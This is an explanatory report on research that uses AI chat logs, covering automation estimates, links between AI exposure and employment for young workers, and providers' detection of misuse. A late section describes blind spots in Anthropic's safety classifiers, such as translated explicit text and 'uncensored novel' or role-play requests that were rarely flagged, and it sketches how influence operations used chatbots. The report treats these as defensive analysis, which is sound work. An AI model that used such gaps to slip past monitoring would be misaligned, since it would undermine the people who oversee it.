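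Anthropic also used the linked data to compare people's expectations with how they used Claude. Those with a larger share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work, and they were more optimistic about its effects on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Since the classifier labelled the sessions without seeing their survey answers, this is modest evidence that the automation label captures a real difference between users. It doesn't show that automation is good for workers, because people who are enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more and expect more. 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%.

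### A year of shared ChatGPT histories

Researchers can also get conversations directly from users. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for a year. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026, or about one per person per week. A language model read the user's side of each conversation and chose its main subject from a list of 28.

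Some of the results support patterns in Anthropic's logs, although they come from a different chatbot and different users. In the Rutgers data, work questions peak mid-morning, and Anthropic found that requests for business correspondence peak at 10 or 11 a.m. Schoolwork questions follow the school calendar, falling by half over the winter break.

Category sizes are harder to compare. Even at their morning peak, work questions make up only about one in nine conversations in the Rutgers data, while OpenAI classified 32% of ChatGPT requests as work in September 2026. Both figures can be right, because Rutgers sorts conversations by subject. If a nurse asks about a drug during her shift, Rutgers could count her question as health and OpenAI could count it as work.

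Even within the Rutgers project, the share of conversations about health depends on the definition. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any other subject. When the researchers used a separate classifier to check every conversation for health, including emotional support, the figure was 22%.

The researchers know which conversations came from the same person, so they can also count people. In the panel, 49% of people had at least one conversation with health as the main or a secondary subject. A reader who saw only the 10.2% could easily think that health questions came from a small group.

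The panel's main weakness is that its members are volunteers. People who agree to share a year of chats are probably less worried about privacy than average, and they may avoid some subjects because they know researchers will read the chats. Company logs have less of this problem, but they don't come with the same information about users' lives.

### Three outside teams and Anthropic's logs

In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups design studies of its logs. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

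The groups could ask any question that Claude could answer about a single conversation, subject to a legal and privacy review. Anthropic's staff helped them phrase the questions for Clio and ran trials on WildChat. Anthropic then ran the final studies itself, and its staff read every cluster before giving the groups only the clusters and totals.

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups were free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic asked them to correct how their drafts described its method, and it made the final decision on which data to share. The table lists what Anthropic changed in the open-ended clusters or removed from them.

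| Group | Conversations studied | Main question | Clusters affected | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | How do people and AI divide work? | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | How do people feel while using Claude? | 3.33%, plus one whole question | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | How much time do coding agents save? | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse and held back only those that described how users got around its safeguards. The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, describes the removed material more broadly, as conversations that did not comply with Anthropic's usage policies. If the Stanford description were accurate, the released data would contain hardly any abuse for researchers to study.

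Anthropic's announcement also slightly changed Stanford's best-known result. Anthropic wrote that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In the paper, the figure is 56% of the conversations that contained a task whose stakes Claude could assess. Since 34% of all conversations contained no such task, the share of all conversations is about 37% (0.56 × 0.66). Similarly, the paper's 67% figure for conversations in which Claude taught the user something leaves out the 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn. The share of all conversations is 47%.

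The Stanford researchers also measured how much control people kept. The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%. A few months earlier, Anthropic had classified 44% of Claude.ai conversations as automation. The gap probably comes from different definitions more than from a change in behaviour. Someone who gives Claude a precise instruction and takes the result would count as leading on Stanford's scale and as automating on Anthropic's. An outside team can therefore study the same company's chatbot with the same analysis system and get a very different result by asking a different question.

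In Oxford's early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This doesn't show which came first, since a friendly user may also draw out a warmer reply. Claude also judged both sides from the same text, so its reading of one may have influenced its reading of the other.

### Can a model estimate the time saved?

METR's study addresses a problem with controlled experiments. In an early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) then began a larger trial, but more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused may be the ones who expect to gain most from it, so METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. Researchers can use logs to study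 people who won't work without AI.

The method, which builds on earlier work by Anthropic, compares two times:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

Nobody observed the first number, so a model estimates it from the session record. In the pilot, METR tested Claude's estimates on tasks from an earlier developer study, for which it knew the actual completion times. The estimates correlated with those times, but Anthropic's August announcement did not include the size of the correlation. METR's preliminary results also suggest that newer Claude models save users more time than older ones.

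METR (2026) had tried a similar method on its own staff, using GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven people. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, and usually too long. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation doesn't rule out a large consistent error. If a model always estimated twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimated time saving would be double the true one. Comparing an older model with a newer one removes that kind of error, so METR's finding about newer models is more reliable than an estimate of the total time saved. The finding could still be wrong if people give newer models different work and the estimates are less accurate for that work.

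Among METR's staff, the estimated time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR regards these figures as soft upper limits on how much more productive people became, for several reasons. Some staff gave their own estimates when asked, and all were lower than those from the transcripts. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In one person's sample, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI.

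When AI speeds up only some tasks, the whole day speeds up by less. Suppose someone spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. In those eight hours they complete what would have taken 20 without AI (4 × 4 + 4), so they are 2.5 times as productive over the day.

### Who chooses what to publish

A company could investigate ten questions and publish only the three answers that help its reputation, which would mislead readers even if every number were correct. Anthropic partly concedes this, writing that AI companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions. Outsiders also can't check results that a company doesn't release in enough detail. For example, Bick and colleagues left Google out of their comparison because its task-level data are not public.

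The pilot partly answers the objection. The outside groups chose their own questions, and Anthropic published the totals it gave them, so others can check the groups' interpretations. Some of Stanford's results were unflattering. Users reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, and the researchers warn that human oversight may weaken where it is most needed.

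Anthropic selected three groups with which it already had a relationship, and left out business and API customers. It could also use its right to protect confidential information to withhold commercially awkward findings, although there is no evidence that it has. The groups could not check Claude's labels against the conversations. As far as Anthropic knows, no other company has run a comparable programme.

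The Rutgers researchers, who didn't need a company's permission, studied whether people check what a chatbot tells them about politics, a question that AI companies have little reason to publicise. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and cited an outside source in 0.36%. These figures miss anyone who checked an answer elsewhere without mentioning it.

Anthropic has invited more researchers to register their interest but hasn't decided how far to expand the programme. It could make selective publication harder by taking open applications, listing rejected proposals with the reasons, and committing to publish certain results before it knows what they are. An outside body could also choose a random sample of conversations and have vetted reviewers check the labels under the same privacy rules as Anthropic's own staff.

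## Testing whether usage signals job loss

Displacement is a fall in employment, hours or hiring because AI does work that people did. The logs contain only its possible beginning, when someone hands a task to a model. Five more things have to happen before anyone loses work:

1. People must spend less time on the task, even after writing the instructions and checking the result.
2. The time saved must lower the employer's costs. An employee who finishes early may keep quiet about it.
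3. Customers must not buy so much more of the cheaper product that the employer needs the saved hours after all.
4. The employer must reorganise the work so that small savings by many people add up to whole jobs.
5. The employer must then dismiss people, cut their hours or hire fewer.

Suppose an agency writes product descriptions for furniture shops. Its writers spend 40% of their time drafting and the rest interviewing makers and checking measurements. AI halves the drafting time, so a description that took 60 minutes now takes 48, which is 20% less labour. If labour is the agency's only cost and competition forces it to pass on the saving, the price of a description also falls by 20%.

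How many more descriptions the shops then order depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the hours needed, as a share of the original hours, are:

0.8 × 0.8^(−elasticity) = 0.8^(1 − elasticity)

The table applies this to an agency that used to sell 1,000 descriptions a month.

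| Elasticity | Descriptions ordered | Hours of work | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 894 | −11% |
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,000 | None |
| 1.5 | 1,398 | 1,118 | +12% |

The agency's conversations would contain the same requests and the same mix of automation and augmentation in all four cases. The agency would have more conversations in the cases where orders had grown more, but an analyst would see the same increase if more agencies had started using AI.

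The result also depends on how much of the saving reaches the customer. If labour is only half the agency's costs, the price falls by 10%, and hours fall by about 6% even at an elasticity of 1.5. If the agency keeps its price and takes the saving as profit, orders stay at 1,000 and hours fall by 20%.

An agency with 50 writers that needs 11% fewer hours has five or six writers too many. If a fifth of its writers leave each year, it can remove those positions in about seven months by not replacing people who leave. This hurts the people who would have applied for those jobs, but a researcher who counts only layoffs will miss the job losses.

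### Young workers in payroll records

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for US employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure, using the β scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

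Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group of occupations it rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure compares the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of their jobs disappeared. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

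The gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the fall was no smaller in the most exposed. Hiring rates, however, diverged between the two groups after 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also joined the payroll records to Anthropic's usage data to test whether the automation label predicts changes in employment. They used three measures together to explain each occupation's change in employment since November 2022. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure, holding the other two constant.

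| Age | Automation share | Augmentation share | Overall Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% | −2.9% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% | 0.0% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% | −2.0% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% |

For the youngest workers, only the automation figure is clearly different from zero. It is still −8.4% with Anthropic's later data, which include API traffic. How people use Claude for an occupation's tasks therefore predicts young workers' employment better than how much they use it. This is the best evidence so far that the automation label captures something relevant to employment, despite the problems with classifying individual conversations.

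The measure assigns no automation to occupations with too little Claude use to appear in the data, so a low score can simply mean that few people used Claude for that work. The average occupation at the lowest automation level accounted for 0.05% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.73% at the highest. This flaw is less worrying because the results were similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little use.

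Timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic collected the first usage data about two years after the study's employment data begins. If companies cut junior staff because sales have fallen, and the remaining staff then use AI to cover the work, the occupation ends up with high automation and fewer young workers, just as it would if AI had caused the cuts. The β scores avoid this problem because they come from job descriptions, not from usage.

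### What else changed after 2022

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. If exposed occupations were also the most sensitive to borrowing costs, higher rates could explain the fall in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 17.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed, compared with 17.9 without the adjustment. However, they estimated sensitivity from interest rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods, so their estimates may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

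The pattern barely changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. This suggests that the pattern isn't mainly due to the many technology companies that hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back afterwards.

Over-hiring outside technology is harder to rule out. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its starting level. A return to normal would have stopped at that level, but the decline continued for more than three years. Still, employment in the two groups of occupations was clearly changing differently before AI could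 have had much effect.

Education is the most troubling alternative explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, the 18-point decline shrank to 9 points and was only marginally significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, it shrank from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. Language models are good at "codified knowledge", the kind people learn from textbooks, and most of what inexperienced graduates know is of that kind. But employers may also have hired fewer graduates for other reasons, such as the disruption of schooling during the pandemic. The data can't easily separate the two explanations because exposure and education overlap so much. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates.

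Lambert and Schindler (2026), discussed in the Stanford paper, propose that remote work is responsible. When they adjusted for remote work in data from professional networking profiles and job adverts, the relationship between AI exposure and employment weakened significantly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could in the payroll data and found that exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attribute the disagreement mainly to the different data, but they also identified junior staff by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used each role's seniority. Neither study includes an experiment that could settle the question.

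Comparing occupations inside the same firm removes the effect of any shock that affects the whole firm. Earlier versions of the Stanford study led with these within-firm estimates, which put the relative decline at 13% and later 16%. The new version leads with a simpler estimate of 19%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the within-firm estimates still show a relative decline but have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

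The result also may not apply to the whole country, because ADP's customers are larger than the average firm and its sample overrepresents workers in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the payroll sample shows a gap of 13.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points, with a margin of error from −5.5 to +1.1. According to the summary, the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects recent revisions to the survey's weights. Even so, the best national estimate is a sixth of the payroll estimate. Yin and Ogut's reweighting showed that results based on usage data are also sensitive to the mix of occupations.

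Government payroll records give some support to the Stanford results. Tucker (2026), summarised by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT appeared, though after adjustment some of the trends may have started before that. An immediate fall would also be surprisingly fast if AI caused it, because few employers could have tested a chatbot and reorganised their work around it within a few months.

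### Studies of unemployment and pay

Anthropic's own study found much less sign of job loss. It used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with the 30% who had none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the unexposed group, but the increase is indistinguishable from zero.

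Anthropic estimates that the study could detect only effects of around 1 percentage point or more, which limits how reassuring this is. Unemployment in the exposed group would normally be about 3%. The study would detect a doubling, as happened to US unemployment in the 2007–2009 recession, but it could miss a rise to 3.7%. In an exposed workforce of 10 million, that rise would leave 70,000 more people without work.

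The two groups also differ in pay and education, which makes them hard to compare. Before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average than the unexposed, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Anything else that affected well-paid graduates differently from cooks and lifeguards could be mistaken for an effect of AI or hide a real one.

Unemployment is also a poor measure for people looking for their first job. A graduate who gives up looking and returns to university isn't counted as unemployed, and many who keep looking have no previous occupation for the survey to record. Anthropic therefore measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Starts in exposed occupations were 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. This fall was barely statistically significant, and there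 was no such fall for workers over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or taken different ones. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts because the labels for the two groups were swapped.

The government's forecast of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every extra 10 percentage points of observed exposure. The theoretical β score has no such relationship with the forecasts. This suggests that usage data contain some useful information, but the forecasts may turn out wrong, and the same news about AI that everyone else read may have influenced them.

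Other researchers have looked for large economy-wide changes and not found them. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab, whose work Anthropic cites, tracked the mix of occupations in the US and found the changes unremarkable. According to the Stanford researchers, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) at the Economic Innovation Group also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

These results are compatible with a serious problem for young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the Stanford sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers would remove at most 0.6% of total employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which growth elsewhere can easily hide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see no sign of widespread job loss, and they found the Current Population Survey too small to give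 clear results for particular ages and occupations.

The national figures don't look like mass displacement either. Fortune (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, with about as many job openings as unemployed people. The article was about the views of Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, who had written that Anthropic did not yet see a significant effect of AI on the US labour market. By November, unemployment had fallen to 4.0%, but payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month and hiring had stalled, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Low unemployment with little hiring favours people who already have jobs over those looking for their first. We would expect these figures if AI were reducing entry-level hiring, but also if employers were cautious for reasons unrelated to AI.

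Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reach a different conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They compared wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on a measure from Anthropic's Economic Index. After 2023, they report, highly exposed occupations had a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" and no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners.

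The 6.7% probably refers to the level of wages rather than their growth rate. Edlich and Slok estimate a loss of $28 billion a year among 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. If annual wage growth had slowed by 6.7%, say from 3% to 2.8%, the loss would have been about $144 each in the first year.

They overstate the result by calling it early causal evidence. Their method controls for permanent differences between occupations and for changes that affect every occupation equally, but it still assumes that, without AI, pay in exposed and unexposed occupations would have changed at the same rate. If call-centre wages began to lag for another reason at the same time, the method would count that lag as an effect of AI.

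The concentration among service workers is also odd, because Claude's users rarely bring it tasks from low-paid service jobs. The 24.3% may therefore come from just a few occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who have data on individual workers' base salaries, found little difference in pay trends between more and less exposed occupations. Their data exclude bonuses, but bonuses matter least for low-paid workers, the group in which Edlich and Slok found the largest effect.

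Edlich and Slok also cite the errors in Anthropic's data as a reason to think their estimate is too low. Bick and colleagues had shown that generic activities such as editing are overcounted in chat logs. This can make some occupations look less exposed than they are, but it can also put the wrong occupations in the exposed group. Such misclassification usually shrinks an estimate if it is random, but can bias it in either direction if it is systematic.

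### Jobs that employers never advertise

A company has information about its own hiring that neither its chat logs nor national statistics contain. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer, using records such as staffing, AI tool use and employee output. By August 2026, AI agents directed by employees were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked.

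At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares, and that the company tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before. If technical staff also tripled, 21 juniors out of 100 became 42 out of 300, so their number doubled. If technical hiring tripled, Anthropic hired as many juniors as before. The figures show that Anthropic shifted its hiring towards experienced people, which a growing company might do even without AI.

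Managers' explanations are important because conversation logs can show engineers giving Claude more work, but not that a manager has cancelled a vacancy. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary.

According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than human-written code. But engineers chose when to start using agents, so some of the increase might have another cause, such as a large project that began at the same time. The comparison also covers only output, the first of the five steps.

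Some of the time AI saves goes into new work, such as managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The share of time employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, according to the Korean summary. Using Claude to manage agents would appear in the logs as more AI use, although that work partly offsets the time AI saves.

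Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff know its product well and it has a commercial interest in showing that the product works. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) cites a Guardian report in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing shortly before the company was expected to go public. The results are more useful as an example of how hiring can change than as a forecast for other employers.

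*Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) reports on 66 interviews that Anthropic also conducted at 58 US companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) explains that the companies hiring less were usually growing and planned to hire fewer people than that growth would once have required. In about a third of cases, the company didn't replace people who had resigned.

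Two of the cases show how such changes escape the logs:

- After it began using an agent to check documents against its approval rules, one company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. The agent's requests might appear in API data as automation. The reviewers had never worked there, so nobody could count them as laid off.
- Executives at another company began to query its databases themselves with Claude's help, and the company decided it could do without junior analysts. If the executives refined their queries over several turns, the conversations would count as augmentation.

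In the second case, matching conversations to tasks gives a better warning of job loss than knowing who sent them. A study that used the executives' real job titles would record more AI use by managers. Task matching would attribute the executives' queries to analysts, whose jobs were the ones at risk.

Contractors bear some of the loss. Nine of the companies cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that offshore contractors were among the first affected. When an offshore contractor loses a US client, the loss doesn't appear in ADP's records or US unemployment figures, because neither ever included that person.

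The interviews also include cases where the employer didn't benefit from the time AI saved. One executive found that staff didn't want to reveal how much time they saved, because they hoped to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. Huxiu reports that among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut costs. Demand is therefore especially important, because a company that raises output can keep its staff only if it finds buyers.

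The sample can't show how common any of this is across the economy. Faisal notes that the researchers chose companies for variety rather than to represent US business. All were paying customers of the company asking the questions. Interviewees may also prefer to credit AI for a hiring freeze that weak sales would have caused anyway, because doing so makes the company sound efficient. A stronger study would compare each company's hiring plans from before it adopted AI with its actual hiring afterward.

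### A design that could identify displacement

To identify displacement, researchers need to know what employment would have been without AI. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't is an obvious approach, and several recent papers take it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn of four problems:

- **Choice:** growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so its apparent effect includes growth that would have happened anyway.
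- **Measurement:** a firm can pay for AI that nobody uses, while employees at another firm use their personal accounts.
- **Anticipation:** managers may stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect to need fewer people.
- **Effects on other firms:** an adopter may take customers from its competitors.

The last problem can reverse the result. Suppose two agencies have 100 writers each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and grows to 110 writers, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. Comparing the two would suggest that AI created jobs, even though together they lost ten.

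Random assignment would solve the first problem. Few employers would agree to avoid AI for years, but a provider could release a new agent to its business customers in random order, with a year or more between the first group and the last. All the customers would still have the older tools, so the trial would measure the effect of the new agent rather than of AI as a whole. The provider should randomize by company rather than by worker, because comparing workers within a company can't detect a job that the company never advertises.

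Not every company would use the agent when offered it, and some in the later group would buy a similar one elsewhere. Researchers can allow for this:

effect on companies that use the agent because of the offer = difference in hiring between the groups ÷ difference in the share using such an agent

If the early group hires 3% fewer people than the later group, and 60% of the early group uses such an agent compared with 20% of the later group, the estimated effect of using the agent is a 3% ÷ 0.4 = 7.5% reduction in hiring. This assumes that the offer affects hiring only through use of the agent, so a company that freezes hiring just because it received the offer would distort the estimate. Usage logs would help by showing which companies used the agent and for what.

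The trial would have to be large and last long enough for companies to change their hiring plans. If annual employment growth varies between companies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 700 companies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. To capture effects on competitors, the provider could assign whole local markets, such as all the accountants in a city, instead of single companies. That would work less well for businesses that compete nationally.

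Researchers would then need to link each company's usage to its payroll, perhaps in a data clean room like the one OpenAI used for employment data. They should record hiring, departures and hours by age and occupation, along with spending on contractors at home and abroad. Output and prices matter just as much, because when sales collapse, output falls along with hours, whereas when AI is displacing people, hours fall but output holds steady or rises.

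Until someone runs such a trial, providers could make testable predictions. Anthropic could use one year's logs to list the occupations in which it expects junior hiring to fall, publish the list, and compare it with the following year's payroll records. The test would be harder to pass by chance if it also included occupations with similar education levels and recent hiring trends but little automated use.

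## Finding misuse in the logs

A safety team needs to know which accounts to ban, not just the totals an economist would use when studying chat logs. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the aggregation thresholds and the cluster audit. It therefore also lets a few authorised staff trace a cluster back to its accounts and read conversations flagged as violations, as Tamkin and colleagues explain.

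One early search found a cluster of several accounts sending a lot of traffic, and staff discovered that their owners were reselling access to Claude without permission. An economic study would probably have discarded the cluster because it had too few accounts.

Safety teams also sample conversations differently from economists, who want a random sample. A safety team often starts with conversations that a model has already picked out, such as those about an election, so the sizes of the resulting clusters can't be used to estimate how people use Claude in general.

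### From a flag to a ban

A typical investigation has four steps:

1. Classifiers check single conversations. They can block a request immediately or flag the conversation for later.
2. Clustering shows whether many accounts are doing the same thing.
3. Investigators read flagged conversations and examine the accounts.
4. The provider bans the accounts, improves its classifiers and sometimes tells governments or other companies what it found.

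According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which describes how the company's investigators work, some investigations begin outside the logs, with a tip from an intelligence partner or with public information.

An example shows why the second and third steps are necessary. Suppose a sample of a million conversations normally contains about ten requests for search keywords about garden furniture, but one week it contains 600 from 500 accounts. Each request is harmless and could come from a furniture shop owner. The jump could come from a spam network or from a popular video that told shop owners to try it. If all 500 accounts were opened on the same day and share a payment card, the video is an unlikely explanation.

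The spam network that Anthropic found in 2024 looked much like this, with many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. Each of these conversations broke the rules on its own, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It banned these accounts because they were coordinated. Clio also caught some abuse that a search for matching text would have missed.

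Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic took no automatic action based only on Clio's clusters. This is sensible because automatic bans could affect users whose conversations Clio had put in the wrong cluster.

### Searching for abuse nobody has defined

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff knew they couldn't predict every way people might misuse this, so they had Claude pick out conversations in which the model was operating a computer, then ran Clio on them. They used the results to adjust the safety measures and act against some accounts.

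In the months before the 2024 US general election, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, and Clio to group them. Some clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff looked more closely at others, read a limited number of conversations and removed some accounts.

Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic's rules prohibit this, but it is a normal part of politics that many people wouldn't call abuse. Someone told only that the company removed accounts for election misuse might imagine a disinformation campaign.

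### Testing the classifiers against a second opinion

Anthropic also uses Clio to find errors in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude.ai conversations at random and had Claude rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

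The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most useful. Clusters with many flags but low concern suggested false alarms. The classifiers often flagged conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game whose combat statistics refer to attacks and damage. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security and conversations about choosing a profile picture.

Clusters of high concern with few flagged conversations suggested that the classifiers had missed some misuse. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules also prohibit. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the other 69% of the role-play may have been harmless, and Claude may have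 refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth, although it is another model's judgment. Any abuse that neither the score nor the classifiers detect will stay hidden. The cluster averages can also conceal disagreements. If the classifiers flag 10 of the 100 conversations in a cluster and the model rates 10 different ones as concerning, the two measures seem to match even though no conversation was flagged by both. A stronger test would be to have people label some conversations from every cluster, including those with low scores on both measures.

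### Evidence from inside and outside the logs

Providers publish threat reports describing some of the operations they have shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company warns that these are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Most of the cases rely on both logs and outside evidence.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. In the logs, OpenAI found users asking in Russian for social media posts to promote the institute. They also had ChatGPT make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise the channels' activity in Russian. On their own, many of these requests could have come from a marketing agency with Russian-speaking staff.

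OpenAI learned most of the rest by looking elsewhere:

- It found the generated posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.
- It checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian food scientist.
- It looked up audience figures. The posts had few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

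A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation that used a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that these reports exposed campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

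A progress report to one's boss can reveal a lot, but its writer wants to look successful, so investigators need outside evidence for any claim about impact. In this case they had some. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that at least some of the false stories spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. However, much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, so OpenAI's logs captured only part of the operation.

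The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation with seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, and the logs contained drafts, pitches to editors and internal reports. A draft in the logs that matches a published article is much stronger evidence than either alone, because it connects ChatGPT's help to text that someone published.

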